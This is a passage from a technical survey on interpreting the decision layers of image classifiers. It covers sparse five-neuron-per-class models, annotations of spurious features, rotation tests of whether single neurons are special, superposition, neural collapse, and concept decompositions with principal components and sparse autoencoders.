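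Each class has five neurons on average, each counting either for or against it. With 50 neurons and 1,000 classes, each neuron is used for about 100 classes. This sharing is intentional, because if a network has few neurons per class but many in total, some of them can become detectors for single classes. Saying that an image was classified as a cardinal because the cardinal neuron was active explains nothing. Equal weights also discourage class detectors, because a neuron with the same weight to two classes cannot affect the choice between them.

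Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, simplified the layer further. Each class has exactly five neurons, every nonzero weight is 1, and there are no biases. They choose the neurons and assign them to classes by maximising

Σ_c Σ_i a_ci w_ci s_i − Σ_i Σ_j r_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i b_i s_i

Here s_i is 1 if the network keeps neuron i and 0 otherwise, and w_ci is 1 if class c uses neuron i and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours neurons whose activation has a high correlation a_ci with the class. The second discourages keeping pairs of neurons with a high similarity r_ij. The third favours neurons that respond to a small part of the image. No two classes may have the same five neurons, which leaves about 2.1 million possible sets. Solving the problem took about 11 hours for ImageNet, and the neurons were then trained further with the assignment fixed.

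Comparing two classes is then very simple. If classes c and k share four neurons, and only c uses neuron i and only k uses neuron j, their margin is

z_c − z_k = h_i − h_j

In QPM, Rottweiler and Doberman differ only in one pair of neurons, both of which respond to the head. Consistent with this, the model misclassified a Doberman as a Rottweiler when the dog's head was out of the picture. A heatmap on the head shows where a neuron responds, but not whether it responds to the head's colour, its shape or something else.

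Training can make the distinguishing neurons less clear. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and gives 0.4 to a rival that shares four of its neurons. The gradient of the log-probability for a neuron is its weight to the correct class minus its probability-weighted average weight across classes. This is 1 − (0.6 + 0.4) = 0 for a shared neuron and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the neuron that only the correct class uses. Training therefore pushes only the distinguishing neurons, which may start to respond to anything that separates the two classes.

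*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with another loss, which rewards all five neurons of the correct class for being more active than the other 45. It also requires more pairs of similar classes to share four neurons. The table compares these models on ResNet-50, using figures from the CHiQPM paper. It includes Q-SENN's predecessor, the SLDD-Model, which also uses 50 neurons but allows weights of any size. The bird dataset contains photographs of 200 species, and the car dataset contains photographs of 196 models.

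| Model | Neurons per class | Neurons in total | ImageNet | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 76.1% | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| Refitted layer only | 5 | 807 to 1,627 | 58.0% | 78.0% | 86.8% |
| SLDD-Model | 5 | 50 | 72.7% | 84.5% | 91.1% |
| Q-SENN | 5 | 50 | 74.3% | 84.7% | 91.5% |
| QPM | 5 | 50 | 74.2% | 85.1% | 91.8% |
| CHiQPM | 5 | 50 | 75.3% | 85.3% | 91.9% |

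CHiQPM's accuracy on ImageNet is within 0.8 points of the dense network's, so a low limit on neurons per class need not reduce accuracy much. The comparison with the refitted layer suggests that the five neurons classify accurately only because further training has changed what they respond to. These models therefore explain even less about the original network than Wong and colleagues' refitted layer does.

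Some of the changes are improvements. Norrenbrock and colleagues tested the Q-SENN method on bird photographs with artificial backgrounds that matched the species during training but not in the test. The dense network reached 39.4% accuracy, a refitted layer alone reached 36.0%, and Q-SENN reached 67.3%. They suggest that repeating the last two steps removes assignments based on backgrounds, but the SLDD-Model reached 64.1% without repeating them. Most of the gain must come from something else, perhaps the loss that spreads neurons over the image or the further training with shared neurons.

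The approach also works with newer networks. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) leaves a pretrained transformer, DINOv2, unchanged and trains a small network on its outputs for each patch of the image. With 50 new neurons and five per class, it reached 88.3% accuracy on birds and 94.0% on cars, compared with 87.9% and 91.7% for an ordinary linear layer on DINOv2's summary of the whole image. The explanation covers only the 50 new neurons, not how DINOv2 computed their inputs.

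### Five neurons with several meanings each

A neuron that serves 100 classes may not have a single meaning. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) concede that no person could name one concept equally important to 100 classes, so they looked for several concepts in each of QPM's neurons. For each neuron, they took the correctly classified training images of its classes and recorded how much of each channel in earlier layers was active. They then reduced each image's record to one number and checked whether the numbers formed separate groups.

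They found an average of 4.9 groups per neuron on ImageNet and 2.6 on the bird photographs. They also trained QPM on birds and cars together. Many neurons were used for both bird and car classes, and the method separated the birds from the cars in every such neuron, although it had no information about which classes were birds. This is good evidence that these neurons are polysemantic. The exact counts are less certain, because the method uses class labels to find the number of groups that best separates the images, so some groups may reflect classes more than concepts.

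MonoQPM replaces each neuron with its separate concepts and assigns each class only the concepts that fit it. To test whether this helps, Norrenbrock and colleagues had MonoQPM and QPM each return a set of possible classes for each image, large enough to include the correct one 88% of the time. On ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as QPM's. Splitting the neurons had removed some of the support for unlikely classes.

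However, MonoQPM's explanation of a single picture is partly circular. To decide which of a neuron's concepts is present, it compares the logits of the neuron's classes and chooses the concept for the class with the highest logit. This keeps the predicted class the same. But if a neuron is used for both gulls and cars, MonoQPM chooses the gull concept because the gull logit is higher, so the concept is not independent evidence that the picture shows a gull.

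### Core and spurious features

A short list can also be useful without accounting for the whole decision, for example to find out whether a network relies on the wrong features. Singla and Feizi call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. For instance, fingers are a spurious feature of the class "band aid".

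For each class, they inspected the five neurons with the highest average contribution over the training images that the network assigns to that class. Averaging favours features that are present in most images. For example, a neuron that adds 10 to the logit in 4% of the images has an average contribution of 0.4, so it ranks below one that adds 0.5 in every image, even though it may determine the predicted class whenever it is active. The average is also computed separately for each class, so a neuron for spotted fur can rank high for both leopards and jaguars without distinguishing them.

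Singla and Feizi's 232 classes were mainly those with the highest and lowest accuracy across several networks. For each of the 1,160 pairs of a neuron and a class, five paid workers saw the five images of that class that activated the neuron most, along with heatmaps and versions of the images altered to increase the activation. They judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A majority chose a separate object or the background for 160 pairs (14%). These spurious pairs involved 93 of the 232 classes.

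Singla and Feizi checked whether the judgements held for more than five images. For each pair, they took the 65 images of the class with the highest activations, about 5% of the class. A second group of workers compared the five strongest of these images with the five weakest, and the heatmaps highlighted the same feature for 95% of the pairs. The judgements therefore hold well for strong activations, but the check does not cover the rest of each class, where the neuron may respond to something else.

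The resulting collection, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 images with masks that mark core and spurious regions.

### Why the neurons came from a different network

The 2,048 neurons in this study belong to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which Singla and Feizi chose because its neurons are easier to interpret. When they alter an image to raise the activation of a neuron in this network, the change is usually visible and shows a recognisable pattern. In an ordinary network, the same procedure often produces noise or invisible changes. Wong and colleagues use feature visualisations from an adversarially trained network for the same reason.

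This choice has two drawbacks. Adversarial training lowers accuracy, from 74.0% to 61.2% in Wong and colleagues' comparison. It also makes a short list less complete, since using only the top ten neurons per class in the original decision layer gave 29.0% accuracy. Five neurons are therefore a sample of those this network uses for a class, and a class with no spurious neuron among them may have some further down the list.

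The judgements also do not apply to the neurons of an ordinary ResNet-50, because neuron 595 in one network has no connection with neuron 595 in another. The masks, however, mark regions of images, so they can be used to test any network. Singla and Feizi added noise to either the core or the spurious regions and measured how much accuracy fell. For the class "drake", noise in any of the spurious regions lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise in any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5%. Overall, however, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of region across four ordinary networks.

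The noise test is evidence that ordinary networks use spurious regions, but it doesn't show which of their neurons do so. Noise also makes the images unlike any in the training set, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the noise itself.

### Ranking images by their spurious features

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) avoid the noise by comparing natural images. They first extended the annotations to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which gave 5,000 neuron-class pairs. Workers judged 630 of these pairs, across 357 classes, to be spurious. A similar check on further images confirmed 95.3% of the pairs. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class as well as the neuron. For example, neuron 595 responds to flowers, which are a core feature for "daisy" but a spurious one for "monarch butterfly".

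They then gave each image of a class a spuriosity score:

spuriosity of image x for class c = (1/m) Σ_i (h_i(x) − μ_ic) / σ_ic

The sum covers the m neurons that are spurious for the class, and μ_ic and σ_ic are the mean and standard deviation of neuron i's activation over the images of that class. Suppose a class has two spurious neurons with means of 2 and 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. An image with activations of 3 and 1 has a score of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. For the class "otter", images of otters in water get high scores and images of otters on land get low scores.

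Wang and colleagues tested 89 networks, and all of them were less accurate on images with low scores. The networks also had their largest accuracy gaps on many of the same classes, which supports using one network's neurons to find weaknesses in others. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matters far more than the training method.

Wang and colleagues closed these gaps, with little loss of overall accuracy, by training existing decision layers further on low-scoring images. The neurons must therefore have contained enough information to recognise many of these images, but the old decision weights used it poorly. Low-scoring images may also be harder for reasons that would affect all networks alike, for example because an otter on land is small or half hidden, but that alone would not explain why further training of the decision layer closed the gaps.

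The gaps were smallest for adversarially trained networks. Since the annotated neurons come from such a network, ordinary networks may rely on spurious features that the annotations do not include.

In some classes the gap was reversed, and networks did worse when the spurious feature was present. This can happen when the feature is even more strongly associated with another class. Many of the high-scoring images in these classes had wrong labels or showed several objects, so the ranking can also help find errors in the data.

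Wang and colleagues also showed that adversarial training does not have to be repeated for each new dataset. They kept the neurons of the ImageNet network and fitted only a new decision layer, which takes minutes. For a dataset of land birds and water birds, they found neurons that responded only to the background. In photographs of faces, the spurious features included a suit and tie for the class "male" and the colour pink for "female".

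Singla and Feizi had warned that their method might miss features such as race or gender, which a heatmap cannot show. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found neurons associated with race in a network that classified hair as blond or brown. The heatmaps showed only that these neurons responded to faces instead of hair. The researchers discovered the association by comparing the images with the highest and lowest activations, where the people had different skin colours. Inspecting five neurons per class can reveal only features to which one of those neurons responds, so a feature spread over many neurons could still go unnoticed.

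## Single neurons compared with combinations of neurons

A feature spread over many neurons can still act as one unit if some weighted combination of neurons varies with it. Each such combination is a direction in a space with one axis per neuron, and a single neuron is the direction along its own axis. The decision layer gives no reason to prefer single-neuron directions to any others.

### Rotating the neurons

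Let h be the list of activations, W the table of decision weights and b the list of biases, so that the logits are z = W h + b. A rotation Q turns the activations into equally many combinations of them, without changing lengths or angles. Its transpose Qᵀ undoes it, so QᵀQ h = h. If we replace h by Q h and W by W Qᵀ, the logits become

(W Qᵀ)(Q h) + b = W h + b = z

Every logit stays the same for every image. In the zebra example, rotating stripes and hooves by 45 degrees gives the combinations u = (stripes + hooves)/√2 and v = (hooves − stripes)/√2.

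| | Stripes | Hooves | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 3 | 3.54 | 0.71 |
| Contribution to zebra | 4 | 3 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Contribution to horse | 0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Contribution to the margin of zebra over horse | 4 | −0.6 | 4.5 | −1.1 |

Both pairs add 7 to the zebra logit and 3.4 to the margin, but they divide these totals differently. Comparing two classes solved the problem of common shifts in the weights, but not the problem of choosing units. Every choice of units divides the margin exactly, and the decision layer provides no basis for preferring one.

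Ordinary weight decay doesn't distinguish single neurons from combinations either, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. A rotation does change the penalty on absolute weights that Wong and colleagues used for their sparse layer, so their refitted layer gives single neurons a special role by design.

### What might make single neurons special

The ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Suppose the weighted sums entering two neurons are 2 and −3, so their activations are 2 and 0. If we rotated the sums by 45 degrees before applying the ReLU, both could be negative (−0.71 and −3.54), and the ReLU would turn both into zero, so no later rotation could recover the 2. So it matters during training which features line up with single neurons, even though the decision layer would work equally well with a rotated version of the finished activations.

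*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests whether activations after training cluster around a "privileged basis", the directions that an activation function such as the ReLU singles out. It argues that these directions predict the clustering better than the neurons themselves do. With a ReLU, the privileged directions are the same as the neurons' directions, but a different activation function could favour others.

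Dropout also acts on neurons one at a time. Suppose it removes each neuron with probability one half and doubles the activations of the rest, which keeps the average logit unchanged. The variance of the logit is then the sum of the squared contributions. This is 16 + 9 = 25 for stripes and hooves and 56.25 + 0.25 = 56.5 for u and v, so dropout distinguishes neurons from rotated combinations. The variance would be lowest, at 24.5, if both neurons contributed 3.5. Dropout therefore favours spreading evidence evenly over neurons, but this does not guarantee that each neuron has one meaning.

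When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet without dropout in its fully connected layers, more texture detectors but fewer object detectors emerged in conv5. They suspect that batch normalisation reduces the number of detectors because it helps the network rotate its units during training, but standard batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, without mixing channels.

ConvNeXt does not apply a ReLU to the values before the output. It averages each channel over its grid and then applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean over all channels, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales and shifts each channel by learned amounts. The results can be negative, so zero no longer means that a neuron is inactive, and a negative value multiplied by a negative weight supports the class. Individual channels may still be special compared with combinations of channels, because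 each of ConvNeXt's 7 by 7 filters processes a single channel.

Layer normalisation also makes contributions more ambiguous. Leaving aside the learned rescaling and shift, the values for each image sum to zero. Suppose three channels have the values 1.2, 0 and −1.2, and their weights to a class are 2, 1 and 0. The logit is 2.4, all of it from the first channel. Subtracting 1 from each weight gives 1, 0 and −1. The logit is still 2.4 because the values sum to zero, but half of it now comes from the third channel. We can subtract a different number for each class, so even a channel's share of a margin is not determined by the network's outputs. The learned rescaling and shift complicate the formula but don't remove this ambiguity.

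### Random directions and the rotation test

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single neurons with random directions, which are random weighted combinations of neurons. For each neuron and each direction, they found the held-out images with the highest activations and compared them by eye. They used AlexNet and a convolutional network trained on MNIST.

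The top images for a random direction looked as closely related as those for a single neuron. One MNIST direction, for example, responded most strongly to digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neurons are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents. But they judged the images by eye, showed only a few examples and did not count how often a direction looked meaningful.

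The top images might look alike for almost any direction because images of the same class tend to have similar activations near the output, so a combination of neurons that is high for one of them is probably high for others. Most of the rows of digits that Szegedy and colleagues show for random directions do consist largely of a single digit.

In their rotation test, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 conv5 channels of an AlexNet trained on scenes and repeated Network Dissection on the result. The rotated channels matched 80% fewer concepts than the originals. If meaningful directions were common, they should have matched about as many. With partial rotations, the number of concepts fell steadily as the rotation increased.

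Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of concepts dropped in both. To test whether a rotated layer is as useful for classification, they froze the convolutional layers of a scene network with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original channels and to 51.7% with rotated ones, so a network can lose most of its readable units and still classify almost equally well.

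The two sets of observations are compatible, but the conclusions drawn from them conflict. Szegedy and colleagues looked at whether a unit's few top images have something in common, while the rotation test measured whether a unit's strong responses match a named concept across a whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues found some rotated channels, such as one that seemed to detect heads, whose top images looked very consistent but whose responses overlapped less with the labelled concept than those of the best single channel.

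The rotation test is the better evidence because it is quantitative, but it used a convolutional layer instead of fc7 and compared neurons only with random mixtures. A typical random mixture gives each of 256 channels a weight of about 1/16 in magnitude, so it mixes many features. Beating such mixtures does not show that neurons are the best available directions.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) includes the missing comparison, though for language models. It measured how well the individual coordinates of one model match those of another model, or recordings of human brain activity. In nearly every comparison, the original coordinates matched better than randomly rotated ones but worse than the best possible choice of axes.

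*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tested whether the same neurons recur in image classifiers when training starts from different random weights, using ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The original neurons of two networks matched significantly better than they did after one network's neurons were rotated, and the match got gradually worse as the rotation increased. Rotation would have had no effect if the axes were arbitrary. Networks with different designs or training data also matched better than chance. Training therefore favours certain neurons, though a match above chance can still leave many neurons without a close counterpart.

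### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Even if neurons are better units than random mixtures, many respond to several unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found this in fc6 and fc7. It synthesised several images for each neuron, starting each one from the average of a different group of similar photographs. Some neurons produced the same hybrid from every starting point, such as a mix of a yellow dog and a bathtub for one fc6 neuron. Others produced a more uniform picture, such as an arch. Synthesised images can mislead, but the photographs for fc6 and fc7 neurons also showed a variety of concepts, unlike those for output neurons.

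*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes one explanation, called superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has perpendicular directions. A layer with two neurons has only two perpendicular directions, but it can distinguish three features if they rarely occur together. For example, neurons A and B could have weights of 2 and −2 for dog, −2 and 2 for car, and 1 and 1 for boat.

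| The picture shows | Neuron A | Neuron B | Dog | Car | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 0 | **4** | −4 | 2 |
| Wheels | 0 | 2 | −4 | **4** | 2 |
| Water | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | **4** |
| Fur and wheels | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | **4** |

The network classifies the first three pictures correctly with only two neurons. Both neurons are polysemantic, since A responds to fur and water, and B to wheels and water. If we labelled them "fur" and "wheels", we would wrongly attribute half of the boat's logit to fur and half to wheels. In the last row, superposition causes an error, because a dog in a car gives the same activations as water and the network classifies it as a boat.

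No direction solves this completely. The sum A + B is highest for water, at 4, but it is also 2 for fur or wheels alone. This unwanted response is called interference, and removing it requires a nonlinear step. For example, max(0, A + B − 2) is 2 for water and 0 for fur or wheels alone. The decision layer has no such step for individual features, so the classification is correct only if the right class has the highest logit despite the interference.

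A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose the layer had to encode only fur and wheels, and that fur gave activations of 2 in neuron A and 1 in neuron B, while wheels gave 1 in A and 2 in B. Both neurons would again be polysemantic, but 2A − B would be 3 for fur and 0 for wheels, and 2B − A would be 0 for fur and 3 for wheels. The features do not line up with individual neurons, but these two combinations separate them exactly.

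### What neural collapse leaves a neuron to tell

Collapse raises a different problem, which is whether the layer still contains information about parts of objects. Papyan and colleagues studied what happens when training continues after a network classifies all its training images correctly. They found that activations gather around their class averages, and that these averages align with the decision weights and spread out evenly. Measured from the overall average, the class averages all have the same length, and every pair forms the same angle. For C classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(C − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes.

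Rotation changes neither lengths nor angles, so a collapsed layer stays collapsed after any rotation. Collapse therefore gives no reason to treat single neurons as special.

In complete collapse, neuron i has the same activation, μ_ic, for every training image of class c. A neuron for leopards' heads would therefore have the same activation for every training image of a leopard, whether or not the head was visible, and the label "head" would give no more information about the image than "leopard" does. The list of contributions would also be the same for all these images.

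Equal angles also mean that the leopard average is no closer to the jaguar average than to the car average. A neuron could still respond to the spotted fur of both cats, but other neurons would have to offset this similarity by responding differently to the two cats.

The contributions would take a simple form too. Let d_ic be the difference between neuron i's average for class c and its overall average. In the limit, w_ci = a d_ic for some positive constant a. With the overall average as the baseline, the neuron's share in the logit of the correct class is

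w_ci (μ_ic − overall average) = a d_ic²

The neuron's share of the correct class's score is never negative, so every neuron would appear to support that class, even one that is less active than usual. The margin over a rival class k would still show differences, because the neuron's share of the margin is a (d_ic − d_ik) d_ic, which can be negative.

Real networks can stop well short of this limit. Wang and colleagues could rank otter pictures by how much water they showed, which requires activations that vary within the class. New images may also cluster less tightly than training images. Before trusting a label such as "head", a researcher can check whether the neuron's activation differs between pictures of the same class with and without a head.

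### Principal components of one class's contributions

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, use this variation within a class to find new units. For an image of class c, let q be the list of contributions, with q_i = w_ci h_i, and let q̄ be its average over the training images of that class. Principal component analysis finds the direction v_1 along which q varies most, then the direction v_2 perpendicular to v_1 with the most remaining variation, and so on. With all directions scaled to length 1, the difference from the average is

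q − q̄ = Σ_l v_l (v_l · (q − q̄))

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The logit is the bias plus the sum of all entries of q. Adding up the entries on both sides therefore gives

z_c = b_c + Σ_i q̄_i + Σ_l α_l, where α_l = (Σ_i v_li) (v_l · (q − q̄))

The first two terms are the same for every image, and α_l is component l's contribution. The sum is exact if it includes all components.

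Suppose two neurons contribute 4 and 3 to the logit on average, and 5 and 5 for a particular image. The differences are 1 and 2. If the components are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the first gives α_1 = 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08 and the second gives α_2 = 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08. Adding these to the average total of 7 gives the image's logit of 10, assuming a bias of zero.

The method has some drawbacks. Features that all images of a class share equally end up in the constant term, so the components explain how a hummingbird picture differs from the average hummingbird picture, not what hummingbirds have in common. Each class also has its own components, which makes classes hard to compare. Adding the same number to a neuron's weights for all classes changes q, and therefore the components, without changing any probability. The components also depend on the choice of neurons, because q multiplies weights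 and activations neuron by neuron.

### Spurious features that the neuron lists missed

Neuhaus and colleagues applied the method to an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each ImageNet class, they took the 128 components with the most variation and synthesised an image for each, starting from plain grey. They kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. One person inspected these for all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second checked the ones the first had marked as spurious. The two agreed on 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

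The researchers were looking for harmful spurious features, meaning features that can trigger the class on their own. Bird feeders, for example, were visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and four different networks classified pictures of a feeder without a hummingbird as "hummingbird". This happened even when bees were sitting on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

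To test other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Each photograph shows the spurious feature for its class but not the object. For 46 of these classes, the neuron-based study behind Salient ImageNet had reported no spurious feature. The missed features include eucalyptus leaves for "koala" and graffiti for "freight car".

This does not mean that inspecting neurons misses 46% of spurious features, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the 100 classes from those in which they had found spurious features, used a different network, and inspected ten components instead of five neurons. The neuron-based annotations cover 357 classes, including at least 124 in which Neuhaus and colleagues reported no spurious features, partly because their criteria were stricter.

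A fairer comparison used the network from the neuron-based study, with five neurons and five components. The bird feeder appeared among the top five components for "hummingbird" but not among the top five neurons. The neurons also duplicated one another more often. For "badger", three of the five had exactly the same five top images. For "groom", four neurons looked much alike, yet the annotators had judged three of them spurious and one core. The components for "groom" separated the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees. Because the components are perpendicular, they can't all follow the same variation, but nothing prevents duplicates among neurons chosen for having the highest average contributions.

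Neuhaus and colleagues also tested whether decisions depend on the components, by subtracting the positive contributions of the spurious ones:

new z_c = z_c − Σ_l max(α_l, 0), summed over the spurious components of class c

They scored each network by the chance that it gives a class a higher probability for a real example than for a picture with only the spurious feature. For their own network, the average score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. They used the same components to choose the pictures, which favours the method. But they also collected ten pictures each for hummingbird, gondola and flagpole without using the network. The network misclassified 6, 8 and 7 of these before the change, and 3, 4 and 0 after it. This test is small, but it supports the conclusion that the components affect decisions.

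### Factorisation and sparse autoencoders

Other methods allow directions that are not perpendicular. Matrix factorisation approximates the activations for many images or image patches as weighted sums of a few directions, usually with no negative weights. A sparse autoencoder, which CODEC uses, typically has more directions than neurons but uses only a few for each input. Its small encoder computes the weight of each direction.

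The example with fur, wheels and water shows how an autoencoder can undo superposition. Its three units could be max(0, A − B) for fur, max(0, B − A) for wheels and max(0, A + B − 2) for water. A is the sum of the fur and water units, and B is the sum of the wheels and water units. For the water picture, only the water unit is active, and it accounts for the whole boat logit of 4. The autoencoder cannot correct the error on the picture of a dog in a car, because A and B have the same activations for that picture as for the water picture.

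In practice, the reconstruction is only approximate. If u_j is the amount of direction v_j and e is the error in the reconstructed activations, then

z_c = b_c + Σ_j u_j (w_c · v_j) + w_c · e

The last term is not the contribution of any unit. For the zebra picture, suppose the reconstruction gives 2.1 for stripes and 2.8 for hooves instead of 2 and 3. The error has no effect on the zebra logit, since 2 × (−0.1) + 1 × 0.2 = 0, but the horse logit loses 0.24. An explanation can therefore account fully for the logit of one class and still give the wrong margin between two classes. A researcher can calculate this term for each image and report it with the other contributions.

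Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, discuss CRAFT, a factorisation method that learns separate directions for each class. When they used it to explain a basketball picture, it gave "basketball" and "volleyball" each a concept for the floor, with nothing to link the two concepts. An autoencoder trained on all classes uses the same units for every class, so one can subtract a unit's contribution to one class from its contribution to another, as with neurons.

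### FaCT and an exact sum

FaCT removes the error term by changing the network. It inserts a sparse autoencoder into a layer and passes the reconstruction, instead of the original activations, to the layers above. The contributions therefore add up to the modified network's logit.

This works even in earlier layers, because FaCT uses B-cos networks. These have no biases, and they replace the ReLU with a factor that depends on how well the input matches the weights. For weights scaled to length 1, a unit's output is

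(w · x) |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

For a given image, the cosine factor is a fixed number, so the unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The whole chain of layers does too, so FaCT can divide a logit among the autoencoder's units and trace each unit's activation back to the pixels.

Contributions that add up exactly to the output do not measure how much the output would change without a unit. With B = 2, weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and inputs of 3 and 4, the weighted sum is 4.8, the cosine is 0.96 and the output is 4.61. Each input contributes half, or 2.30. Removing the second input lowers the output by 2.69 rather than 2.30, because the cosine changes too.

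Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also tested the contributions by removing units, starting with those that contributed most. Logits and accuracy fell faster than when units were ranked by two other measures of importance. Some of the early drop came from a few units that were active for every image, probably because they encode average activations. Such units can contribute a lot without corresponding to anything in the picture. When the researchers left these units in place, FaCT's ranking still did best.

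The autoencoders had 8,192 or 16,384 units, and adding them lowered the B-cos networks' accuracy by less than 3%. In a study, 38 participants rated the units as easier to interpret than the networks' own channels. FaCT also helped trace why a network misclassified a basketball picture as "volleyball". Units for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes, while one unit contributed only to volleyball and another only to basketball.

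### Whether the units are the same each time

An explanation is less convincing if repeating the analysis gives different units. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on the same DenseNet-121 (another convolutional network) but with 8, 16 or 32 active units per position. To measure stability, they paired the directions of two autoencoders as closely as possible and averaged the similarity of the pairs, so identical sets would score 1. The scores were 0.76 for an earlier layer and 0.70 for the last block. They cite a score of 0.5 from another 2025 study, which changed only the random seed. That study used other networks and data, so the difference does not show that FaCT is more stable. Both results show that the units can change even when the network stays the same.

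| Units | Do they add up to the original logit? | Same units for all classes? | Evidence on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Yes | Yes | Fixed for a given network, and match across training runs better than rotated neurons |
| Class-wise components | Yes, with the constant term | No | Fixed for a given network and set of images, unless two components have equal variation |
| Matrix factorisation | Only with an error term | Not in CRAFT | Can depend on the starting point |
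| Sparse autoencoder added afterwards | Only with an error term | Yes | Score of 0.5 across random seeds in one study |
| FaCT | No, but exactly to the modified network's logit | Yes | Scores of 0.70 and 0.76 across sparsity settings |

None of the autoencoder scores comes from retraining the classifier itself, which would probably change the units further. For class-wise components, other networks provide indirect evidence. Neuhaus and colleagues searched each of these networks for the direction that varied most closely with a spurious component of their own network, then subtracted that direction's positive contribution. This raised the average score of every network they tested that was trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but often only slightly, for example from 0.803 to 0.819 for a large ConvNeXt. The other networks therefore contain related directions, but because the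 researchers searched for them, the result does not show that analyzing each network separately would have found the same components.
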